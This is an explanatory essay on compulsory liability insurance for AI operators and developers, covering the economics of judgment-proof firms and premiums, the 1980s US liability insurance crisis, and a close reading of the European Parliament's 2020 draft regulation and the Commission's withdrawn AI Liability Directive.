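# Compulsory insurance for AI liability and what happens if insurers withdraw

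## How compulsory liability insurance works and how cover disappears

Liability insurance pays the claims that other people bring against the policyholder. An insurance mandate is a legal duty to hold such a policy before doing a particular activity. Almost every country has one for driving a car. Since 2020, several proposals have extended the idea to artificial intelligence. That year, the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems (roughly, those who control the risk of running a system that could do serious harm) to hold liability insurance. Other proposals would put the duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

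This kind of mandate makes permission to operate depend on a contract with a private company, which is ordinarily free to refuse. If it refuses, the activity stops, regardless of the regulator's view. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, warn that a duty that only insurance can satisfy turns insurers into "de facto licensors of AI". A firm can also lose usable cover without being refused outright.

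### The firm that cannot pay

Faure and Li illustrate liability with a restaurant robot that collapses while carrying plates. The owner bears the loss of the broken dishes and ruined carpet, but if hot food burns a guest, the guest has a claim of the kind liability insurance is meant to cover. Depending on the law and the facts, the software developer may have to pay if the design was faulty, or the restaurant owner may have to pay if they ignored the instructions. The guest doesn't have to prove fault under strict liability, whereas a negligence rule frees a defendant who took proper care from having to pay.

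Legislators make liability insurance compulsory so that victims receive their compensation even when the liable party has too little money, and so that this party takes as much care as it would if it had to pay in full.

Suppose a firm has $100 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1 million, because a court can take no more than the $100 million it has. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the same example for an individual, with dollar amounts a thousand times smaller.

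Now suppose that a precaution costing $3 million a year would halve the chance of the accident.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the harm | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to others | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| The firm's own expected loss, uninsured | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Premium for $1 billion of cover, if it follows the risk | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

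The precaution costs $3 million and saves society $5 million. An uninsured firm would save only $500,000 by taking it, so it declines. If the firm has a policy for the full $1 billion, priced according to its risk, the precaution cuts its premium by $5 million, so it spends the $3 million. The firm has no more assets than before, but it now pays for the risk through annual premiums it can afford.

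The firm would not buy that policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that it could otherwise leave with the victims. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a risk-neutral party in this position buys no cover, and that a risk-averse one buys none until its assets pass a critical level. This is the argument for making insurance compulsory. It does not extend to a firm with $5 billion in assets, which already stands to lose the whole $1 billion. Faure and Li would accept a duty to insure only where serious damage and insolvency could occur together. They note that recruitment software, which the draft AI Act treated as high-risk because it can harm human dignity, need not threaten anyone's solvency.

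The size of the required policy affects how much care a firm takes. In Shavell's 2005 model, a party that must show that its cover and remaining assets total a given sum takes as much care as it would if the harm were that large. Halving a 1% chance of harm reduces the expected loss by 0.5% of that sum, so the $3 million precaution pays for itself only if the sum is at least $600 million. A mandate for $500 million of cover would fall just short, because the firm has only about $95 million left after its premium.

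The asset level at which an uninsured firm buys the precaution also depends on the liability rule. Shavell's 1986 article finds that incentives to take care are stronger under negligence, because proper care removes liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. In the example, the firm buys the precaution once its assets reach about $300 million under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as part of proper care, and $600 million under strict liability. The firm with $100 million declines it under either rule.

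All of this assumes the insurer can see the precaution. If it cannot, the premium stays at $10 million whatever the firm does, and a fully insured firm has nothing of its own at stake. Even partial cover weakens the incentive a little, because paying the premium reduces the assets the firm could lose. Shavell concludes that in that case a mandate may be worse than a rule requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets. That ranking is not settled for every kind of accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework the model for accidents in which care reduces the size of the harm instead of its likelihood, and find that the best policy could be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity.

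Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful about insurers as regulators. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer.) He cites environmental studies that detect the judgment-proof effect in practice, including one in which an insurance mandate improved outcomes. He expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm bystanders, who can't protect themselves by refusing to buy a dangerous product. Customers can, which already gives the seller a reason to be careful. Shavell makes a similar point about customers. But Trout also lists insurers who underpriced risks to win market share, or who taught clients to meet formal requirements rather than reduce risk. The incentive argument depends on whether underwriters can tell good safety work from bad inside an AI company, and a law requiring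 insurance can't ensure that they can.

### What goes into a premium, and which risks insurers can carry

The $10 million premium in the example is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, which insurers call the actuarially fair premium. An insurer could not stay in business charging only that amount, because the price also has to cover the expenses of selling the policy, inspecting the firm and handling claims.

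The premium must also cover the cost of capital. An insurer collecting $10 million a year would need 100 years of premiums to fund one $1 billion claim, so it must hold extra money in case a large claim comes sooner. *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Logue, 1996) describes this buffer, which the industry calls surplus and which equals an insurer's assets minus its liabilities. The more variable the losses, the more surplus the insurer needs, and the owners of that money expect a return. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer holds $300 million of capital against the policy and its owners want a 10% annual return. That adds $30 million to the annual premium, three times the expected loss. The rate on line, which is the premium divided by the most the policy will pay, rises from 1% to 4% before expenses.

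The last component is a loading for ambiguity. An underwriter who can say only that the yearly chance is between 0.5% and 3% will lean towards the higher figure, and at 3% the expected loss alone is $30 million. The firm may sincerely believe that its risk is at the bottom of the range. Faure and Li describe this gap, in which an operator thinks the danger is small and a less informed insurer demands a high price. With these made-up numbers, the premium exceeds $60 million for a firm that owns $100 million. Only the part of the premium that falls when the firm becomes safer gives it a reason to take care, so a loading that stays the same whatever the firm does adds no incentive.

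To keep these loadings small, insurers need data on past losses from which to estimate probabilities, and a new technology has few such losses. They also need to know what the law will count as a liability. Faure and Li list unsettled questions about who is liable for harm caused by AI and how a claimant proves causation, and each of these questions widens the range of possible payouts.

Insurers must also deal with moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency of policyholders to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection arises because cover appeals most to firms that know they are high-risk. If the insurer charges everyone the same price, safer firms leave and the average claim rises. Insurers usually respond with deductibles (the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays), inspections, and prices that vary with risk. These all require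 information about the individual firm, which Faure and Li expect to be expensive to get for digital risks.

Finally, an insurer wants a large pool of policyholders whose accidents are unrelated. If a thousand operators each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, and their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than twenty less than once in five hundred years. But if all thousand run their systems on the same underlying model, and a fault in that model is the only source of claims, the insurer gets on average ninety-nine years with no claims and one year with a thousand. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once.

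Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many insured parties suffering losses at once from one cause. This is a particular worry for AI because many businesses build on the same few models. A mandate for frontier developers has a related limit, because insurers would have only a handful of developers to spread the risk across.

Insurers pass on part of their large risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, so they can sell more policies than their own surplus would support. Reinsurance spreads an accumulation over more balance sheets, but the losses remain just as connected. Capacity, the total cover that insurers and reinsurers are willing to sell for a risk, therefore depends partly on companies that the policyholder never deals with.

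### Four ways to lose cover

Market withdrawal is the loss of usable cover, and it takes four forms. In a mild case the firm can still buy something.

The simplest way for cover to disappear is refusal, when an insurer declines to quote or lets a policy lapse at the end of its term. In GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988), a survey by the audit office of the US Congress, nearly three-quarters of the responding large organisations said they had needed basic environmental liability cover in 1985–86 and could not buy it.

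A high price can have the same result. In the worked example, a rate on line of 10% would make the premium $100 million, which is everything the firm owns. The firm would be unable to operate even though an insurer was still offering the policy.

A buyer's total cover can shrink even if it remains insured. When no single insurer will provide enough cover, buyers stack policies in layers, and each policy starts paying when the one below it is used up. If one insurer withdraws, the total limit falls. *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* reports that in the mid-1980s insurers cut the cover of Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million, while Mississauga, Ontario, paid twice as much for $7 million of cover as it had paid for $15 million. A mandate with a fixed minimum above these reduced limits would have put both cities in breach even though they were still paying premiums.

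Exclusions, which remove a type of loss from the policy, are harder to notice. A firm can still show a regulator a valid certificate of insurance, and the gap comes to light when someone is hurt. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI in this way. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1986) describes how the American industry rewrote its standard business policy that year. The new forms widened the exclusion for pollution, capped total payments under every type of cover, and included a "claims-made" version. The older "occurrence" policy covered an accident during the policy year even if the victim sued decades later, while a claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. For slow harms such as asbestos disease, this can determine whether the insurer pays anything. GAO warned that some victims might find it harder to recover their losses.

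### The hard market of 1985–86

Liability insurance moves in cycles. In a soft market, premiums are low and cover is easy to find; in a hard market, premiums jump and insurers cut back, often for many kinds of customer at once. The standard example is the American liability crisis of late 1984 to mid-1986. Logue reports that premiums in the main liability lines rose by hundreds of per cent within months. Abraham's *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* reports that some risks, including day-care centres and nurse-midwives, could not get cover at any price for months at a time in some states. However, GAO's 1988 survey found that most common types of cover stayed on sale, and that large organisations' median premium increases ranged from 43% to 214%, depending on the type. Their insurance costs rose from 0.3% to 0.6% of receipts, a serious burden but rarely enough to bankrupt an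 organisation. GAO added that its sample could not identify small groups in worse trouble, and a mandate for one new technology would apply to such a group.

Economists and lawyers have argued about the cause ever since. The US Department of Justice blamed the courts. Product liability cases in federal district courts had risen 758% between 1974 and 1985, and the average verdict in product cases had risen from about $395,000 to $1.85 million. Logue objects that a ten-year rise in awards might explain a ten-year rise in premiums, but not a jump within months. Others suspected collusion, since American insurers are partly exempt from antitrust law and their rating bureau had publicly urged higher prices. But the industry had many competitors, and Abraham, borrowing a point from the legal scholar George Priest, doubts that a cartel would refuse to sell to people willing to pay very high prices.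 Logue still thinks the bureau may have made matters worse.

Falling interest rates must have played some part in the rise in premiums, because insurers earn money on premiums before they pay claims. Abraham estimates that this could account for a rise of 50% at most, and only in lines where claims take years to settle. Harrington and Danzon, in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, look instead at the years of cheap cover before the rise.

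The explanation with the widest support among economists is a shortage of capacity. Unexpectedly large losses shrink the industry's surplus, and insurers can safely write less business until they raise new capital, which is slow and expensive. Abraham adds that European reinsurers pulled back from the American market towards the end of 1984. The capacity explanation accounts well for high prices, but *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* argues that it does not explain the most prominent feature of such crises, which is that some buyers cannot get cover at all.

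Logue proposes an additional cause. Insurers expected the 1986 tax reform to reduce the value of deductions for future claims, so they had reason to declare larger reserves beforehand. Larger reserves reduce an insurer's reported surplus, and therefore its capacity. Abraham attributes the last part of the increase to insurers losing confidence in their forecasts of court awards and charging more because of that uncertainty. Winter's *The Liability Insurance Market* (1991) also explains the cycle by uncertainty and unequal information.

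No single explanation covers everything, as Abraham acknowledges. The explanations based on capacity and lost confidence are the troubling ones for anyone drafting a mandate, because they mean a firm can lose its cover when insurers lose money on other business or are frightened by a few verdicts, even if its own conduct hasn't changed. In 1986 a business with no legal duty to insure could keep operating uninsured, but a mandate that accepts only insurance would force it to close.

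## Reading the duty: the European Parliament's 2020 text

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposes a mandate of roughly that kind. It is a resolution, adopted on 20 October 2020, with a draft regulation of fifteen articles attached. The draft never became law. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, so the resolution asked the European Commission to do so, and the Commission took a different route in 2022. The draft is still useful to anyone writing an insurance duty for AI, because a new text could easily repeat its gaps.

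### Where the idea came from

The European Parliament (2017) had already raised compulsory insurance in a resolution on robots, using car insurance as its model. Motor insurance covers the mistakes of human drivers, but members wanted robot insurance to cover everyone in the chain who might be responsible. They suggested that the producer could buy the policy and asked for a fund to pay victims where no insurance existed. EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) quotes Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade body, objecting to "a blanket compulsory insurance scheme".

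In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the Commission, recommended strict liability for whoever controls and benefits from a risky system. The group thought compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm, and the less able the operator is to pay for it. It warned that insurers might not cover a risk nobody has experience of, in which case a law requiring proof of insurance could "effectively prevent the deployment of the technology". As partial remedies, it suggested capping liability or accepting other financial security, meaning any proof that the liable party can pay, such as a bond or a bank guarantee. Wherever insurance was compulsory, the group wanted a back-up fund for harm done by uninsured or unidentified technology.

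The Parliament adopted the caps but not the back-up fund, and it allowed for alternatives to insurance only in one obscure phrase. The first version of its text, drafted in May 2020 by Axel Voss, the German member in charge of the file, was simpler. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020) put the duty on only the "deployer", who decides to use the system, and trusted insurers to develop whatever cover was needed. Voss's colleagues changed both points before the final vote.

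### Who is liable and who must insure

Article 4(1) of the European Parliament's draft makes the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for any harm the system causes. Under Article 4(3), the operator cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care or that the system acted autonomously. Its only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control. The draft does not require operators of other systems to insure, and it makes them liable only for fault, although Article 8 requires them to prove that they were not at fault.

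Article 3(c) defines high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Strict liability, and with it the insurance duty, applies only to systems listed in an annex. The Parliament left that annex blank, so the draft as adopted would have required nobody to insure until someone filled it in. Voss had listed drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines that clean public places, most of which could injure a stranger in the street. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, uses "high-risk" for a different list.

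"Operator" covers two kinds of party. The frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. The backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support. If a delivery company runs a fleet of pavement robots, it is the frontend operator, and the firm that keeps updating their navigation software is probably the backend operator. The firm's status is uncertain because, as *AI and Civil Liability* (Galbois-Lehalle, 2021) notes, the backend definition may require all of its elements at once. A firm that designs and supports the software but buys its data from a broker might fall outside it.

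Many developers might also avoid the duty because the definition in Article 3(d) excludes any backend operator whose liability the EU's Product Liability Directive already covers. That directive makes producers pay for harm from defective products but doesn't require them to insure. But the insurance duty in Article 4(4) applies to "the backend operator", a term with its own definition that lacks this exception. A software company that counts as a producer might therefore be exempt, or it might have to insure against a liability that the regulation does not impose on it. Copying these definitions today would extend the ambiguity to more companies, because the EU revised the directive in 2024 to cover digital technologies (Bertolini, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*).

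Article 4(4) requires the frontend operator to ensure that liability insurance covers the operations of the system, and the backend operator to ensure that business or product liability insurance covers its services. Both policies must be "adequate" in relation to the compensation the regulation provides for. The European Parliament did not name an authority to check the policies or set a penalty for operating without insurance. It also did not give victims the right to claim directly from the insurer (direct action), although that right is standard in motor insurance and the Parliament cited the EU's motor insurance directive as its model.

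An operator does not have to buy a separate policy to meet the duty if insurance it already holds under another law pays the same amounts for the same kinds of harm. An ordinary motor policy would probably be enough for a driverless car. The same exception applies to "existing voluntary corporate insurance funds", a term the draft does not define.

### How much cover is adequate

Article 5 limits what an operator has to pay to €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for damage to property or for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Faure and Li expect insurers to find claims for immaterial harm harder to predict, and give the example of an online advertising system that discriminates against someone.

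When one accident injures several people, Article 5(2) reduces each payment in proportion so that the total stays within the limit. Suppose a robot injures ten people and each has losses of €1 million. Their claims total €10 million, but the limit is €2 million, so each person receives €200,000.

Recital 16, in the explanatory part of the draft, supports a different result. The European Parliament justified the low ceiling there by saying that the regulation deals only with harm to "a single person resulting from a single operation". If the limit applies to each person separately, all ten victims receive their full €1 million.

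The drafting history helps explain the mismatch. Voss had proposed a total limit of €10 million for injuries to "one or several persons", with the same rule for sharing it out. The adopted version lowered the sum and applied it to "an affected person", but kept the sharing rule almost word for word. Article 6(2), also kept from Voss's proposal, places compensation for injury within the €1 million limit meant for property, apparently because of a wrong cross-reference. Taken literally, it would halve the payments again.

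| Reading of the limit for ten people with €1 million of injury each | Total paid | Each victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Voss's version: €10 million per accident | €10 million | €1 million |
| Article 5(2) as adopted: €2 million per accident | €2 million | €200,000 |
| Recital 16: €2 million per person | €10 million | €1 million |
| Article 6(2) taken literally: €1 million per accident | €1 million | €100,000 |

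A court would probably apply Article 5(2), since recitals cannot override articles and the sharing rule would have no purpose if each victim had a separate limit. But an underwriter has to set a price before any court rules. Under Article 5(2) of the adopted text, an operator would owe at most €2 million for the injuries in one accident. Under recital 16, each victim would have a separate limit, so ten deaths could cost up to €20 million, and the maximum would depend on how many people were nearby.

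Even the narrower reading does not cap the loss from a shared fault. The limit applies to "the same operation of the same high-risk AI-system", but the draft does not define "operation". If a bad software update makes fifty robots crash on one morning, the insurer may face a €2 million limit for all the crashes together or for each robot, which is the accumulation problem again.

Low limits make cover easier to find, which is why the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies suggested them. A limit of €2 million is much less than the cover that the city of Hartford carried before the crisis of the 1980s. But low limits also weaken the incentive to take care. If the robot has a 1% yearly chance of the accident with ten victims, a precaution that halves the chance is worth €50,000 a year to the people it protects, but it reduces the operator's expected liability by only €10,000. Unless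 the victims have some other claim, for instance for a defective product, the cap leaves even a very rich operator with no financial reason to spend €30,000 on the precaution, just as if it were a firm that could not pay the full damages.

Faure and Li point out that a mandate does not need such a cap. A legislator can require insurance up to a fixed sum and leave liability above that sum unlimited. Galbois-Lehalle also objects that the caps apply only to high-risk systems. For harm from any other system, national law sets the compensation, and in France or Belgium it may be more generous. A victim could therefore receive less for the same harm if the system that caused it was classed as high-risk.

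Article 7 gives people with physical injuries 30 years from the date of the harm to claim. For property damage and immaterial harm, the period ends 10 years after the loss or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first. The draft does not specify whether the policy must be occurrence or claims-made. With a claims-made policy, an operator would have to keep renewing its cover for decades after switching the system off. If the operator closed and the cover lapsed, a victim who claimed in year 20 might have no policy to claim against, even though the operator was properly insured on the day of the accident.

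Article 11 makes operators jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. An operator that has paid can recover part of the money from the others, in proportion to each one's control over the risk. If one of them is bankrupt, Article 12 requires the others to make up the shortfall. Joint liability protects victims when one operator has lost its insurance. But an insurer covering a backend operator with hundreds of business customers also takes on part of the risk that those customers are uninsured, and has to charge for it.

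### When an operator cannot get cover

None of the fifteen articles deals with an operator whom insurers refuse. Article 4(4) has no exemption or grace period, and insurers have no duty to sell cover, so the operator would have to stop using the AI system or break the law. In paragraph 24 of the resolution, the European Parliament stated that uncertainty about the risks "should not make insurance premiums prohibitively high", but it put nothing in the draft regulation to prevent this.

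Changes to the annex would take effect six months after the Commission adopted them, so an operator whose system was added would have six months to find a policy. The same delay would apply to removals, so the Commission could not lift the duty quickly if cover disappeared. It might not be able to lift the duty at all, because Article 4(2) allows it to delete a type of system only when that type no longer poses a high risk, and insurers' withdrawal does not reduce the risk. The Commission could also change the list of sectors in which a system counts as high-risk, though recital 14 would limit such changes to once a year.

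In paragraph 21, the European Parliament wanted strict liability to apply to an unlisted system after "repeated incidents" of serious harm. If the Commission then added the system to the annex, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. Suppose a new kind of robot hurts people in March and again in June, and the Commission lists it in December. The operator becomes strictly liable for the March accident, but its insurer had priced the policy for fault-based liability, and the operator cannot buy the missing cover retroactively. As Galbois-Lehalle observes, the resolution does not explain how many incidents count as repeated or who decides, and the rule does not appear in the draft articles. Legislators who added it would have to reconcile it with the six-month delay.

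The draft also provides little public money to fill gaps in insurance cover. In paragraph 25 the European Parliament rejected a publicly funded compensation scheme at EU level. Voss had argued that such a scheme would burden taxpayers for no good reason, since the market would fill any gap. In the final resolution, members were less confident of this. They accepted in the same paragraph that insurers lacked data on AI risks, and predicted that leaving mandatory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce uniform policies at disproportionately high premiums. They asked the Commission to work with the industry on better products.

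Recital 22 encourages member states to set up special compensation funds in two situations. The first is an exceptional event that harms many people and causes losses far above the limits in Article 5. A fund for such an event would be temporary. The second is harm from a system that is not yet on the high-risk list and so has no compulsory cover. Neither situation includes the victim of a listed system whose operator tried to buy insurance and failed. The fund the European Parliament proposed in 2017 would have paid that person.

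The Commission would have had to review the regulation every three years. Article 14 requires it to collect figures on accidents, claims and the compensation insurers have paid, but does not mention premiums or refusals to insure. An insurance shortage as brief as the American one of the 1980s could begin and end between two reviews.

### Faure and Li's objections

Faure and Li argue that the Parliament chose the wrong test for deciding who must insure. The definition of high risk covers the severity and likelihood of harm and the system's autonomy, but not whether the operator could pay. Their example, recruitment software, comes from the AI Act's list and fits the 2020 definition poorly, since that definition is about random harm. The draft's own figures support the objection better, because a car maker worth billions can pay €2 million without help but would still have to hold a policy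 or an accepted fund. The Parliament could reply that motor insurance is compulsory for rich drivers too, because checking everyone's finances would cost more than it saved. That reasoning works for millions of drivers, many of whom have few assets, but is weaker for a few dozen robot operators, whose accounts a regulator could read.

Their complaint that the duty falls on too many parties has good support in the text. Two operators must each insure against the same accident, and since each may have to pay the victim in full, each insurer has to allow for the whole loss. International conventions usually give the duty to one party, the one who controls the activity. Motor insurance works similarly. The policy attaches to the car, the victim claims directly from its insurer, and the insurer then pursues anyone else at fault, such as a software supplier. Bertolini also wants a single responsible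 operator, so that victims and insurers know in advance who will pay. The Parliament came close to this position. In recital 22 it called for research into linking insurance to the product instead of the person, and the frontend duty already requires cover for the system's "operations", whoever buys the policy. A single policy bought by the backend operator to cover both parties might satisfy Article 4(4).

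Faure and Li also object that the Parliament treated insurance as the only acceptable instrument. In their summary, the nuclear liability conventions require "insurance or other financial security", and the EU's guidance on storing carbon dioxide underground accepts bank guarantees, escrow accounts and letters of credit. New and highly specialised industries often rely on such arrangements. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but paid enormous sums from its own resources. Shipowners cover one another for oil pollution through mutual associations, and many hospitals share malpractice risk in a similar way.

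The phrase "existing voluntary corporate insurance funds" in Article 4(4) qualifies this objection. Voss's draft did not contain it, so members added it between May and October, and Faure and Li do not discuss it. The phrase must refer to something other than an ordinary insurance contract, or it would add nothing. A captive, which is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, seems to fit, and so might money that a company has formally set aside for claims. A bank guarantee or a bond does not fit, because neither is a fund. It is doubtful whether a mutual pool run by several operators fits.

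The word "existing" narrows the concession further. It may mean funds that existed when the regulation took effect, or funds that exist when the operator needs them. On either reading, a large company with a captive already in place could still meet the duty if insurers withdrew, while a start-up would have no such fund and little money to create one. The wording is also too loose. Faure and Li accept self-insurance only if someone monitors whether the money is adequate, but under Article 4(4) the duty is met if the fund is "considered" to cover the required amounts. The European Parliament did not specify who would decide this, or what would stop a failing company from spending the fund on something else. Faure and Li are therefore right that the draft offers most operators no real alternative, although it does offer one to large companies with existing funds, which are the least likely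 to need it.

Faure and Li's warning about insurers becoming "de facto licensors" follows from this. They would introduce a duty to insure only where the market clearly offers enough cover, and they found no evidence that it would do so in every sector the draft might reach. Insurers already have this kind of power over cars. If insurers refused to cover fully autonomous vehicles, as Faure and Li think they might, existing motor insurance rules would keep those vehicles off the road without any new AI law. European countries have had this arrangement for decades, but their insurers have a long record of car accidents to work from, which they would lack for a new kind of street robot.

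## Deciding whether to require insurance yet: the Commission's choice and the withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* in 2022 in response to the Parliament's resolution. The directive would have helped victims prove claims about AI and required the Commission to consider compulsory insurance some years later, but it did not mandate insurance itself. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Anyone who proposes a mandate now still has to address the Commission's reasons for waiting.

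The directive dealt only with fault-based claims, in which the victim normally has to prove the harm, the defendant's fault and the causal link between them. Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system, as defined in the AI Act, to hand over evidence about it. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Article 4 made causation easier to prove. For example, if a delivery company sent a robot outside the area its instructions allowed and the robot hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian would still have to prove that the company had breached its duty and that the robot's behaviour had caused the injury. But the court could presume that the breach had led to that behaviour unless the company proved otherwise, so the pedestrian would not have to explain how the software worked.

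### The options and their estimated costs

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), published with the directive, compares three options. The most modest is to adopt only the easier-proof rules. A stronger option adds strict liability for businesses operating certain highly autonomous systems, possibly with compulsory insurance. The Commission preferred the third, a "staged approach" that would introduce the easier-proof rules and leave strict liability and insurance to a later review.

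The strict liability option resembled the Parliament's draft and listed the systems it covered in an annex. The Commission would have chosen systems that could cause frequent or severe harm to the public. Autonomous drones and vehicles might qualify, but a stationary robot in a closed-off area probably would not. Consumers would be exempt because they have little control over how such a system behaves. Unlike the Parliament, the Commission included in the insurance duty a right for victims to claim directly against the insurer. As in motor insurance, an insurer that had paid could recover the money from anyone else responsible.

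The Commission would have harmonised the defences to strict liability and left other details to national law. Those details would presumably have included any cap on damages, so an insurer might have faced a different maximum in each country. At a Commission webinar in 2020, several participants said compulsory insurance needed caps because insurers could not calculate the cover without them. Car industry representatives doubted that EU-wide caps would work, since member states calculate damages differently.

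The European Commission's estimates for the options were as follows.

| | Easier proof, with or without a later review | Easier proof and strict liability | Easier proof, strict liability and compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in yearly liability premiums across the EU | €5.35–16.1 million | €8.89–26.82 million | €12.44–37.57 million |
| Victim's saving on the cost of proof, per case | about €2,000 | about €2,500 | about €2,500 |
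| Defendant's extra legal costs, per case | €200–1,600 | €100–1,500 | €100–1,500 |

The estimated savings for victims are based on the assumption that expert evidence costs €4,149 more when AI is involved. The Commission assumed that easier proof would remove at least half of that extra cost, and that strict liability would remove at least 60%.

The Commission describes the last two premium figures as rises of 25% and 35% in all liability premiums paid in the EU. That cannot be right, because the Commission puts those premiums at more than €42 billion a year, and 35% of that is almost €15 billion. The amounts in euros imply a base of only €36–107 million, so the percentages must apply to a small part of the market. Subtracting one column from the other puts the estimated cost of the insurance duty itself at between €3.6 million and €10.8 million a year for the whole EU.

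The estimate is low partly because the Commission expected strict liability to apply to few products. It thought a duty to insure would raise premiums further by restricting insurers' use of exclusions and limits. It also expected the shortage of accident data to raise prices only temporarily, and the AI Act's safety rules to help underwriters in the meantime.

All of this assumes that insurers would sell the cover. As evidence that they would, the Commission cited a specialist broker, a magazine article about AI insurance and a Munich Re product that lets AI providers guarantee their systems' performance to customers, which is different from covering injured bystanders. The Commission did not estimate what would happen if insurers refused, but it rejected a broader scheme, strict liability for all AI, partly because it was unsure that insurers could cover so many different technologies.

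The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body, gave the draft a verdict of "positive with reservations" in *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It asked the Commission to analyse the insurance duty explicitly and to be more open about its estimates, because the economic study behind them had not modelled the options as written. The Commission admitted this in the final version and added some explanation, but its analysis of insurance remained a few paragraphs long.

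The public consultation is also weak evidence about insurance. It drew 233 responses on AI, and the figures below concern only strict liability. Among businesses, 70% opposed common minimum rules that would let countries go further, and 42% opposed fully uniform rules. Among EU citizens who answered, 77% supported uniform rules. Four of the seven consumer organisations supported minimum rules, and none wanted uniform ones.

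On insurance itself, the Commission reported only that citizens, NGOs and research institutions "tended to agree" with a duty to insure and that businesses tended to disagree. Yet in the memorandum introducing the directive, it wrote that citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions "strongly supported" strict liability coupled with mandatory insurance. The published figures do not justify that claim, least of all for consumer organisations.

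### Why the Commission chose to wait

The European Commission called compulsory insurance a "market entry requirement" and concluded that firms must be able to tell with near certainty whether it applies to them. In 2022 it could not offer that certainty. Most of the systems it had in mind were not yet on sale, so it did not know how they would work or who would control them. It also thought that making claims easier to prove might protect victims well enough without strict liability.

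The Commission scored each option from −5 to +5 on six criteria. The strict liability option received 21 points and the other two received 24, because it scored one point lower on each of legal certainty, proportionality and coherence. It scored lower on coherence because an AI machine might be subject to strict liability when an ordinary machine doing the same job was not. All three options scored the same on efficiency, which included the cost of premiums, so the Commission's own cost estimates were not its reason for rejecting compulsory insurance.

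Making claims easier to prove scored the same with or without a later review, because the immediate effects were identical. The Commission chose to include the review largely for political reasons. It could acknowledge the Parliament's request and the support for strict liability from outside business, while sparing most businesses strict liability for the time being. The Commission also expected insurance prices to be more stable by the time of the review, when insurers would have more data.

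### The review clause

Article 5 of the directive would have required the Commission to report to the Parliament and the Council within five years of the deadline for putting the directive into national law, which was two years after it entered into force. The report was to examine whether the easier-proof rules were working. It was also to evaluate whether strict liability was appropriate for the operators of certain AI systems, and "the need for insurance coverage", taking into account the effect on the uptake of AI, especially by small firms. The Commission would have attached a legislative proposal only "where appropriate", so the article did not guarantee that insurance would become compulsory.

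If the directive had entered into force at the end of 2024, member states would have had until the end of 2026 to apply it, and the report would have been due at the end of 2031. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to signature. At that pace, and with more time for member states to pass national laws, an insurance duty would probably not have bound anyone before the mid-2030s.

On the same timetable, member states would have sent the Commission data every year from the end of 2028. In recital 31, the Commission wanted the review to consider whether the insurance market had developed "appropriate solutions". But the evidence it listed for the monitoring programme came mainly from public authorities. It included reports on court cases and settlements, information collected under the AI Act, and studies of product safety and motor insurance. The list did not mention premiums, refusals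 or exclusions. The only plan for consulting insurers was a survey or workshop, which the Commission suggested in the impact assessment.

Such a review could have found that AI had injured few people and that courts had handled their claims well, but missed that operators could no longer buy cover.

### The insurers' case against a mandate

The trade body Insurance Europe, which had objected to blanket compulsory cover in 2017, also opposed a mandate under the new directive. In an early paper, it called compulsory AI cover "truly counter-productive", and in October 2024 it called for the whole proposal to be withdrawn (Insurance Europe, 2024). It set out its fullest case in January 2025.

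In that paper, Insurance Europe argued that strict liability with compulsory insurance works only when the risks are similar, insurers have enough data, and the market has adequate competition, enough reinsurance and insurers willing to sell. In its view, AI met none of these requirements because the term covers so many different products and uses. If the law set minimum terms that insurers could not offer at an affordable price, some producers would have no cover.

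This is a strong argument against requiring insurance for every system within the directive's scope. It is weaker against the Commission's option of a short list, since an insurer can treat delivery drones as one class of risk and driverless cars as another. The conditions are also partly circular, because insurers gather claims data by selling policies, and a mandate would give more of them a reason to start. But a mandate cannot guarantee reinsurance capacity.

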